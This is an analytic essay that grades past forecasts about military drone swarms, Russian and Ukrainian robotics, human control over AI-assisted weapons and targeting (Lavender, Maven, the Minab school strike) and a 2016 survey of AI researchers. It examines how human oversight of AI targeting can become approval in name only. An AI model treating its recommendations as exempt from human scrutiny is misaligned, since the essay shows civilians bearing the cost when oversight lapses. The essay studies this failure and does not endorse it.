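In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, Scharre (2014) argued that cooperating robots had the potential to bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. He expected much of the technology to be widely available, so he advised the United States to learn to use swarms first and then keep innovating.

Kredo (2014) turned it into something closer to a forecast in a newspaper article, *‘Swarms of Cooperative, Autonomous’ Robots to Hit Battlefields*. He wrote that swarms of highly intelligent robots would reach the battlefield "in the near future" and might start an arms race. Scharre (2015) gave a much longer timescale a year later, when he testified to a Senate committee about changes in warfare that would unfold over "the coming decades".

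The two versions should be scored against different deadlines. If "near future" means up to five years, the deadline for Kredo's version was October 2019, and no army had convincingly used a coordinated swarm in combat by then. The deadline for Scharre's version is 2035 at the earliest.

Combat use since then has been modest. Israel reportedly flew a coordinated group of drones over Gaza in 2021. Ukrainian units have reportedly used small groups, often of about three, with software that works out when each drone should strike. These groups meet a strict definition of a swarm, but they are far smaller than the swarms of hundreds in the American plans.

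Much of what people call a swarm is just a large number of drones. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes "swarms" in the 2026 war with Iran, in which drones costing a few thousand dollars each forced the defenders to fire interceptors worth millions. The United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles, which will take four to five years to replace. But there is no evidence that the drones coordinated with one another. The group of Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 cannot have coordinated by radio, since none of them was transmitting.

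The Defense Science Board had described an attack much like those in the Iran war. In one of its scenarios, an enemy sends many small aircraft against a helicopter refuelling point. The aircraft have crude aim and don't coordinate, but enough of them land in the right area to stop work there, and the defenders run out of ammunition. The board called this a swarm, though it doesn't meet the definition used here. The board was right about the effect of large numbers. Its scenario also shows why coordination mattered less than its promoters expected, since an attacker with enough cheap drones can do without it.

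### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an effort to acquire cheap drones quickly to counter China. It came after the 2014–2016 period, but it tested the same promise against a clear number and date. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the goal was to field "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

Officials sounded confident throughout. Responsible Statecraft reported that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who launched the programme, said in August 2024 that it was on track. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, testified that it had made "enormous strides towards" fielding multiple thousands, a claim that could be true with almost any number delivered.

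DefenseScoop reported that the number was below the goal at the deadline. That month, a Pentagon official cited AeroVironment's delivery of "hundreds" of its Switchblade loitering munitions as proof of success, according to Aviation Today (2025). At an exercise in California, a crewless boat drifted away after its rudder failed, and software on several boats misidentified objects, according to participants.

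The next drive, Drone Dominance, focused on small attack drones that a pilot steers by video. Its orders were larger, but the delays were similar. RUSI counted 22,320 systems ordered under the Pentagon's drone initiative, but fewer than 3,000, or about 13%, had arrived by mid-2026. Deliveries were picking up that summer, though Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* found that only three companies had completed their orders. One of them, Neros, delivered 2,400 drones in early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. Another was the American arm of a Ukrainian company that already mass-produced these drones.

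### The Defense Science Board's dated projects

The board's autonomy study contains some of the most detailed proposals of the period. Many of them had both a timetable and a budget, including these four:

| Project | Proposed timetable | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater drones that find and help destroy mines | Handed to the Navy's 5th Fleet after four years | $60 million a year for three years |
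| Automatic response to cyberattacks | Limited demonstration within one year, full operation within three | $50 million a year for two to three years |
| Ten or more cooperating aircraft that support Marines | Exercise within three years | $40 million in total |
| "Swarm games" between attacking and defending teams | Every year | $25 million a year |

The board described the Marine project in specific terms. The aircraft would scout, jam enemy radios, relay messages and carry dummy weapons in the exercise. They would stay airborne for at least 12 hours, and a squad of at most three people would recover, refuel and relaunch one in under 15 minutes. Soldiers would request help through an app without having to steer the aircraft.

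The four projects are only recommendations. The armed services decided what to do, and Congress decided what to fund. Each project is best read as a conditional prediction that the Pentagon would have the result by a given date if it paid for the work. The public record doesn't settle whether the four were funded, so the fair mark is "cannot be judged". DARPA's OFFSET experiments had something in common with the swarm games, but they were another agency's project with different rules.

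DARPA designed Sea Hunter, a crewless ship, to follow submarines. At its christening in April 2016, Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work said he hoped such ships might operate in the western Pacific in as few as five years. The Navy sent Sea Hunter and three other crewless ships there in 2023, seven years later. That doesn't contradict Work, because "as few as" gives only the earliest date. The ship succeeded as an experiment, but four vessels are far short of a robot fleet.

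### Russia's 30% target

Russia had the most ambitious target, which was for remotely controlled and robotic platforms to make up about 30% of its combat power in 2025. English readers learned of it through second-hand accounts such as a January 2016 blog post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016). The target was the best-known goal of a programme for military robotics up to 2025, which Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, announced in December 2014, as reported in Al Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). The programme itself was secret, according to Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, in CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020).

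Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, cites a different version from a 2017 Russian army journal, in which robots were to reach 30% of the army's "weaponry and hardware". That is not the same as a share of combat power, since a rifle counts as hardware but contributes little combat power. The 30% figure may also come partly from Russian beliefs about the US military. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia’s Military Robots*, quote a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030.

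Checking a percentage requires deciding what counts as a robot and what the total includes. Russian writers disagreed about what counts as a robot. Thomas quotes an official of Russia's defence research agency who in 2015 included remotely controlled machines, and a 2019 military journal whose definition required a robot to function independently of a human. The first definition covers every piloted drone, while the second excludes almost all of them.

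The choice of total matters just as much. Imagine an army with 10,000 crewed vehicles, guns and aircraft, 500 ground robots and 20,000 small drones. If only the ground robots count, the robotic share is 500 out of 10,500, or about 5%. If the drones count too, the share is 20,500 out of 30,500, or 67%. But the drones could be classed as ammunition, since most of them explode on their first flight, and the share would then return to 5%. If the crewed equipment costs $2 million per item, the robots $20,000 and the drones $500, robots and drones together make up 0.1% of the value.

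The real figures vary just as widely. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that unmanned systems now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions. Ground robots carry about 0.2% of Russia's military supplies by volume, according to a study by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch, summarised in Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. Russia's use of unmanned systems could therefore be called a success or a failure, depending on which figure is cited.

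When Popov promised special units of combat robots in February 2016, the military expert Viktor Murakhovsky agreed that Russia was developing new machines but thought a serious "leap forward" would have to wait for artificial intelligence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016).

In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Marcinek and Han (2023) found that Russia wanted robots to replace soldiers, whereas the United States usually wants them to support soldiers. Russia also hoped that cheap robots would make its rivals' expensive weapons a poor investment. But it lagged behind the United States, Israel and China, and its first armed drone entered service only in late 2020.

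RAND concluded that Russia could reach 30% by 2025 only on paper, according to *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (Re: Russia, 2023), a review of the study. Official documents used words like "robotic system" for equipment that merely automated a manual task. Real robots broke down often, cost too much for mass use, and were vulnerable to sanctions because up to 80% of their parts came from abroad.

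RAND's judgement holds up well for the machines in the original programme. The Uran-9, a small robotic tank with a cannon and missiles, lost contact with its operator 19 times in trials and couldn't fire its cannon while moving. It has not appeared at the front in Ukraine, according to Defence Blog. Sanctions were less of an obstacle than RAND might have hoped, because Russia gets about 90% of its electronics from China. The study appeared just before small drones came to dominate the war.

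Russia did eventually get ground robots, though more modest ones. In April 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteer groups had delivered several hundred in 2024 and that "many more" would follow in 2025 (TASS, *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army*, 2025). Defence Blog describes the promised increase as tenfold. It apparently didn't happen, since StateWatch still put output at hundreds a year in April 2026. That low figure is fairly credible because StateWatch was arguing for sanctions on the manufacturers and had no reason to understate their output.

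If the target meant that robots would make up 30% of the army's combat vehicles, Russia missed it. The army has several hundred robots, most of which carry supplies and don't fight, and many thousands of crewed combat vehicles. Even 900 robots would reach 30% only if there were no more than 2,100 crewed vehicles. If the target meant 30% of total combat power, the result depends entirely on how one counts drones, so the original claim can't be judged.

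Russia intends to form about 190 unmanned-systems battalions, most of which will fly drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Its plans for ground robots are less developed.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine set a much larger target with a much shorter deadline. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said his ministry would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than twice the total for 2025. Military Times also reported that he eventually wanted robots to do all front-line supply work.

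The announcement came less than eleven weeks before the end of the half-year, when Fedorov must have known how many contracts were signed or close to it, so it was more like a progress report than a forecast. Signing contracts is also easier than building robots. It isn't clear whether the ministry reached 25,000 by the end of June, or how many of the machines have arrived.

There is much better evidence that Ukrainian troops use ground robots heavily. According to Fedorov, they carried out more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026. War on the Rocks reports that robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment. It also reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade increased its robotic deliveries from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. These units are probably among the keenest users, so their figures don't describe the whole army.

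Commanders accept robot losses that would have ruined a peacetime programme. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a trip of 64 kilometres. The alternative was to send people along the same route.

Fighting robots are rarer. In the summer of 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots, and the defenders held up a cardboard sign to surrender. Soldiers controlled the machines remotely throughout, so the attack is little evidence of what autonomous robots can do.

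### Did the war produce the numbers?

RUSI estimates that Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. No American or Russian plan from 2014–2016 came close to that figure. The most likely reason is that the war created a demand that the planned programmes lacked.

Russia offers the best comparison because it tried both an ambitious ground robot and a simple one. Its years of work on ground robots before 2022 produced the Uran-9. Then drones made it deadly to move within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front, and soldiers needed something expendable to carry food and ammunition. Engineers from Buryatia in Siberia, with help from military bloggers, began work on a simple tracked carrier called the Kuryer in early 2024. By the end of that year, at least 50 were in the combat zone. The Kuryer does far less than the Uran-9 was supposed to do, which is largely why Russia could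 make it in quantity.

Ukraine's experience is similar. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, counts about 300 companies that make ground robots, up from none in 2022. Front-line units can order equipment directly from manufacturers through a digital system, so a design that fails at the front soon loses customers. Under the older American method, officials wrote the requirements years before soldiers used the equipment.

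Demand can't be the whole explanation. The United States fought Iran in 2026 and still waited for most of its drones, because its suppliers lacked components. Russia needed ground robots about as badly as Ukraine did but built far fewer. Ukraine had a worse shortage of soldiers, and it let many small firms sell to the army quickly. Both countries also drew on a civilian drone industry that existed before the war. The Defense Science Board cited estimates that consumers were buying more than a million drones a year by the mid-2010s.

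Planning also helped somewhat. The volunteer club behind the Kuryer had access to money from Russia's defence research agency, founded in 2012. According to Bendett, Russia's stock of military drones grew from fewer than 200 in 2012–13 to more than 2,000 by 2020, before the full-scale war. Planned programmes could deliver thousands of machines, but only the war led to millions, and ground robots still took two or three years to arrive in quantity.

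By 2016, the Defense Science Board had worked out much of how to field cheap machines in large numbers. Its undersea study advised the Navy to adapt commercial vehicles, set a firm price cap, run several small projects at once and let sailors experiment with the results. Ukraine's suppliers did many of these things independently. The planners were right that cheap machines in large numbers would matter, but they expected them to be more autonomous and better coordinated than most turned out to be.

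### The marks

Several American plans can't be judged because public information runs out after the announcement. Agencies publicise a launch or a successful test, but they have little reason to announce that a programme has shrunk. Some of these plans probably failed, so the table may make the planners' record look better than it was.

| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
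|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms reach the battlefield in the near future | Kredo's account of Scharre, October 2014 | October 2019 | No convincing combat use by then | Did not come true |
| Swarms change warfare over the coming decades | Scharre, 2014–2015 | 2035 or later | Small coordinated groups have flown in combat | Not yet due |
| A ship launches 30 swarming drones | Office of Naval Research, April 2015 | End of 2016 | Nine had flown in formation by April 2015; the later result is unclear | Cannot be judged |
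| Companies build 1,000 Perdix drones | Strategic Capabilities Office, January 2017 | End of 2017 | 103 flew together in 2016; later production is unclear | Cannot be judged |
| Four projects deliver on schedule if funded | Defense Science Board, June 2016 | 2017–2020 | Funding and results are unclear | Cannot be judged |
| 30% of Russia's combat power is remotely controlled or robotic | Russian target, reported January 2016 | End of 2025 | The share is tiny or very large, depending on how one counts drones | Cannot be judged |
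| Same target, applied to ground combat vehicles | Same | End of 2025 | Russia had hundreds of ground robots, mostly for supplies | Did not come true |
| For comparison: Replicator fields multiple thousands of systems | Pentagon, August 2023 | August 2025 | Deliveries fell short of the goal | Did not come true |
| For comparison: Ukraine contracts 25,000 ground robots | Fedorov, April 2026 | June 2026 | Use grew fast; the number of contracts is unclear | Cannot be judged |

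## Warnings and assurances about human control of weapons

The officials who planned drone swarms also promised that people would stay in charge of them. When the Pentagon announced the Perdix test, William Roper said, "Humans will always be in the loop" (Reagan 2017, *Military Unleashes World's Largest Drone Swarm*). Analysts outside the government warned that control could fail anyway. The most prominent was Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

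Warnings and assurances are both hard to score. A single event can break a promise that contains the word "always" or confirm a warning of a rare disaster. A decade without such an event cannot fulfil the promise and does little to refute the warning.

### The Third Offset and its assurances

An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's advantage in numbers. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, traces the idea to President Eisenhower, who expanded the nuclear arsenal in the 1950s to balance the larger Soviet forces. A second offset in the 1970s led to precision weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China and Russia had many precision weapons of their own, so Robert Work and his Pentagon colleagues wanted a third offset.

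Work's answer was human–machine teaming. Machines would do what people do slowly or badly, such as searching huge amounts of data or reacting to a cyberattack, and people would make the important decisions. His plans included software that advises commanders, crewed aircraft that fly with robotic ones, and networked weapons that keep working under jamming.

Supporters of human-machine teaming often cited chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov began to promote matches in which each player used a computer, and these pairs beat people and computers playing alone. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, used the same example but added that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person contributes nothing and may introduce mistakes.

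In March 2016 Work said that the Pentagon would not give machines the authority to kill, except where events move faster than people can react. He added that a rival might be more willing to give machines that authority, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Roper's promise is easier to break because it allowed no exceptions.

Roper's promise, read literally, was untrue when he made it, because the Phalanx gun and similar defences could already fire without approval, but he was probably talking about new systems such as Perdix. He also predicted that they would help people "make better decisions faster". The Defense Science Board had likewise expected autonomy to improve the quality and speed of urgent decisions, provided people could tell when a system was working outside its competence.

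### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 of 2012, the American policy behind these assurances, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous drones must also be designed so that they don't pick new targets for themselves if they lose their radio link.

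The January 2023 revision kept the standard of human judgment and the senior reviews. It added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the reviewers. Both versions regulate weapons, so software that only recommends targets falls largely outside them, even if a commander acts on every recommendation.

The next major argument was about contracts with AI suppliers. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans for either use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies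 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then went to court.

The war on Iran began the next day. The disputed limits had little effect on how the United States used AI in the war, because Anthropic had not objected to software that helps people choose targets.

### How Scharre expected control to fail

Scharre's argument starts with software errors that testing misses. Software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing can reduce that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most do no harm until the machine is used in an untested situation. For example, when eight F-22 fighters first flew across the international date line, all their computers shut down.

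An autonomous weapon acts on such a flaw until somebody stops it, so the damage depends on how long it operates and how far it can reach. Scharre compared two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that its crew has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistake civilian transmitters for military radars, the Harpy is more likely to find such a transmitter. A drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

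The flaw also exists in every copy of the weapon, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers would hardly ever do. Scharre therefore thought that autonomous weapons might make fewer errors than people and still be more dangerous, because one failure could kill friendly troops or civilians along a whole front.

His last step is the "flash war", in which opposing machines trigger each other faster than commanders can react, as trading programs did in the crash of May 2010. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices fall too fast (more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015), but wars have no outside authority that can stop both sides.

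Scharre wanted a person to approve each attack, acting as a circuit breaker so that one failure wouldn't lead straight to the next. He illustrated the benefit with a case from Kosovo in 1999. An American crew was steering a bomb towards a suspected radar when the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. They diverted the bomb into a field three seconds before impact.

But approval can also be a formality, and Scharre's evidence was the Patriot, an American air defence missile. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing the crew. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the computer's judgement. Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Nine days after the Tornado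 was shot down, interference produced a false missile track, and an operator switched another battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it would then fire by itself. The battery fired and killed an American pilot. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. People failed to prevent either one, although they did stop the batteries before more aircraft were lost.

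Press coverage made Scharre's warning stronger. Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the weapons "could be uncontrollable" in real conditions. Gizmodo, in *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*, wrote that they "would likely be uncontrollable". Scharre had written that a complex system may be predictable and safe under most conditions, and that the problem is not knowing where those conditions end. He gave no probability or date.

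### Why ten quiet years prove little

No fleet of autonomous weapons has turned on its owners, and no flash war has broken out. This is only weak evidence against Scharre's warning, because a decade without catastrophe can be likely even if the warning was right. If it meant a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, for example, the chance of ten safe years in a row would be 0.98^10, or about 82%.

| Chance of an accident each year | Chance of ten quiet years |
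|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |

How much a decade without an accident should change someone's mind depends on the size of the predicted risk. Someone who initially thinks a 2% yearly risk and no risk at all are equally likely should still give the warning a probability of about 45% after ten years without an accident (0.82 ÷ 1.82). If the warning had been of a 20% yearly risk, its probability would fall to about 10%. At 2%, the chance of having no accident would fall below 5% only after nearly 150 years.

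The space shuttle shows how a run of safe missions can mislead an organisation. After the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers had put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe missions before *Challenger* were consistent with the managers' estimate, but there was also a 79% chance of such a run if the engineers were right. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

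A period without accidents is much better evidence of safety when accidents used to be common. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate, a ten-year period would pass without a loss less than 4% of the time. The Navy then introduced a strict safety programme and by 2003 had lost no submarine certified under it, a record unlikely to be due to luck.

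The calculation for autonomous weapons also assumes that armies were using them throughout the ten years. No country is known to have fielded a large fleet, so the decade was an even weaker test of Scharre's warning than the 82% suggests. Nor have autonomous forces faced each other in a crisis, which is the condition for a flash war. Russia and Ukraine have both tried such weapons, but they were already at war.

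If this reasoning protected a warning indefinitely, nobody could hold the forecaster to it. Someone scoring the warning can look for smaller failures that should occur in the meantime if the argument is right. The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These near misses support Scharre's claims that machines fail in unexpected ways and that a sceptical person can limit the damage. The most important evidence since 2016 concerns whether people remain sceptical.

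### Target recommendation in Gaza

That evidence comes mainly from target recommendation systems, which don't fire weapons. They combine sources such as satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, look for patterns that suggest a military target, and give users a list of possible targets. A person approves or rejects each entry, and someone else carries out the attack. These systems meet Roper's condition because a human is in the loop.

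In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described one such system, Lavender, in the Israeli magazine *+972*. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. They said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

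If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that was 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account, but six officers described much the same practice, and the army didn't deny that the database existed.

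### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart grew directly out of the Third Offset. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven to use software to label objects in drone video. The project became the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. The system now combines intelligence on one screen and helps staff pick targets and plan strikes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many targets before the war and teams worked in parallel, so this average isn't the time anyone spent on a decision. But careful checking takes hours of work for each target. At four hours each, 1,000 targets would need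 500 eight-hour shifts.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) described a court filing in which the government said it had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. Musk had signed a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, but the letter did not cover this use.

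On the first morning, 28 February, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a pharmacy in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more and said that military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible.

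A Bloomberg investigation in September gave the fullest account of the cause. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, it cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, because AI was only one of four causes the officials named and the Pentagon had published nothing. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that an analyst's warning about the data went unheeded before the strike.

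Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but it may be right in a narrow sense, because if an old file still listed the school as part of a military base, Maven could have processed the file as designed. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

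The Pentagon has released very little. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that officials had also delayed an intelligence review. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), officials intended in October to withhold the findings until after the November elections. They still had not published them by 26 November.

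### Machines acting alone, or people approving too fast?

Nothing published so far suggests that a machine launched the attack on Minab by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role remains unresolved. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

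If so, humans stayed in the loop as promised, but the promised benefit did not follow. As a hypothetical example, suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. With a human in the loop in both cases, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors let five through, while hurried reviewers who catch 10% let 45 through.

Speed may not be the main cause. In 1999, without any such software, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. Even a slow and careful officer can approve a bad target if the file is wrong. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the share of mistaken strikes before and after Maven, but the Pentagon hasn't published those figures. Whatever the cause, more strikes at the same error rate would mean more mistakes. At one serious error per 1,000 targets, 13,000 targets would produce 13.

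*Ghost in the Machine* objects to the officials on different grounds, calling the belief that a human in the loop makes war ethical "a puzzling leap of faith", since people chose to firebomb Tokyo after careful thought. That is a fair point against treating human approval as a moral guarantee, but Roper had promised better decisions, which is a lower standard.

Gaza and Minab also show a weakness in Scharre's argument. He expected people to prevent mass failures because they make different mistakes. This protects less when they all approve recommendations from the same database, because a stale record or a biased score can mislead hundreds of reviewers in the same way, much as a software flaw would affect a fleet of drones. Semi-autonomous warfare may therefore be closer to the danger he described than he thought. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*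 (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer drew a similar lesson and called the danger familiar.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could well be good at finding files that nobody has updated for years, but it would also give reviewers another reason to trust a computer's output. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

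The evidence so far supports Scharre's warning about human approval in name only more than it supports the officials' promise of better decisions. It doesn't yet support his larger warning about fleets of autonomous weapons, because humans were still involved in causing the harm in Gaza and Minab.

### The marks

Work and Roper set no deadlines. Where a claim needs one, the table uses the end of 2026, about ten years after they spoke.

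| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–machine teams take a central part in American warfare | Work, 2014–2016 | End of 2026 | Maven helped to strike over 1,000 targets in a day | Came true |
| A human approves every attack by an American weapon | Roper, January 2017, read literally | None | Defensive guns could already fire without approval | Did not come true |
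| Same promise, for new systems only | Same | None | No confirmed breach, but "always" has no end | Not yet due |
| Machines help people make better decisions faster | Same | End of 2026 | Targeting became faster; nothing published shows that it became better | Partly came true |
| Too much trust in software leaves humans in the loop in name only | Scharre, February 2016 | End of 2026 | Israeli officers described this in Gaza; the evidence on Minab is incomplete | Partly came true |
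| One flaw makes many autonomous weapons fail together | Same | None | No country is known to have fielded a large fleet | Cannot be judged |
| Opposing autonomous weapons start a flash war | Scharre, 2015–2016 | None | No such forces have faced each other in a crisis | Cannot be judged |

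## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, marked ten years on

Scharre and Roper gave no probabilities with their warnings and promises, but AI researchers did in a survey conducted in May and June 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and when they would outdo human workers at everything. The ten-year dates passed in mid-2026, so most of the answers about tasks can now be scored.

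### Who answered, and what "feasible" meant

Grace and colleagues wrote to the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (about 21%) replied. The survey took around 12 minutes. The invitation didn't mention its subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to take part. Most respondents worked in universities. They came from much the same regions as a random sample of non-respondents, but their work had about 40% fewer citations on average.

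Each person saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. Each task got answers from 24 to 52 people, split between two forms of the question, so some of the medians below may come from only a dozen or so answers.

A task counted as feasible if a leading lab with ample money and staff could get it working within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Forecasters therefore don't lose marks when labs simply weren't interested in a task, but it is hard to prove that a task wasn't feasible. If no program has beaten the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds, for example, the reason may be that no lab has seriously tried. The definition also gives forecasters some extra time, since anything a lab managed in December 2026 was already feasible that June.

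### How the wording moved the answers

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. The two question formats measured the same belief but produced different answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller account by the research group that ran the survey, reports that people who gave years estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while people who gave probabilities estimated a 30% chance over the same period.

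The same thing happened with many of the tasks. People who named years gave a 50% chance that AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years, while people who gave odds put the chance at 27.5%. Adding up the second group's odds for all 32 tasks gives an expected total of about 13 feasible by mid-2026. Estimating the odds from the first group's dates by linear interpolation gives about 18.

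Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a much larger difference. Some respondents were asked first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Those who named years put an even chance 90 years away, compared with 40 for the question about tasks. The estimate for jobs should have been no later than the one for tasks, because a machine that does every task better than people can also do every job. Estimates also varied by where respondents took their first degree. The combined estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 30 years among those who studied in Asia and 74 among those who studied in North America.

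Grace and colleagues didn't know which form of the question was more accurate, so they averaged the results from both. Averaging means fewer predictions can be scored today. Among people who named years, 28 of the 32 tasks had a median date of 2026 or earlier, compared with 20 in the averaged figures.

Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind before the question arrived. Of the 32 median dates, 15 are exactly ten years away.

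### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow a year for the definition of "feasible", Levermore compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. Respondents had expected about 9 tasks to be achieved by then, and Levermore judged that 10 had been.

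For the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, Levermore needed a probability for each task at 5.5 years. Respondents had named only three dates per task, so Levermore rounded down to the last one that had passed. A task with a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. The few tasks below 10% went up to 10%. The published marks reproduce the score:

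| Chance after rounding | Met | Not met | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All 32 tasks | 10 | 22 | 6.80 ÷ 32 = 0.21 |

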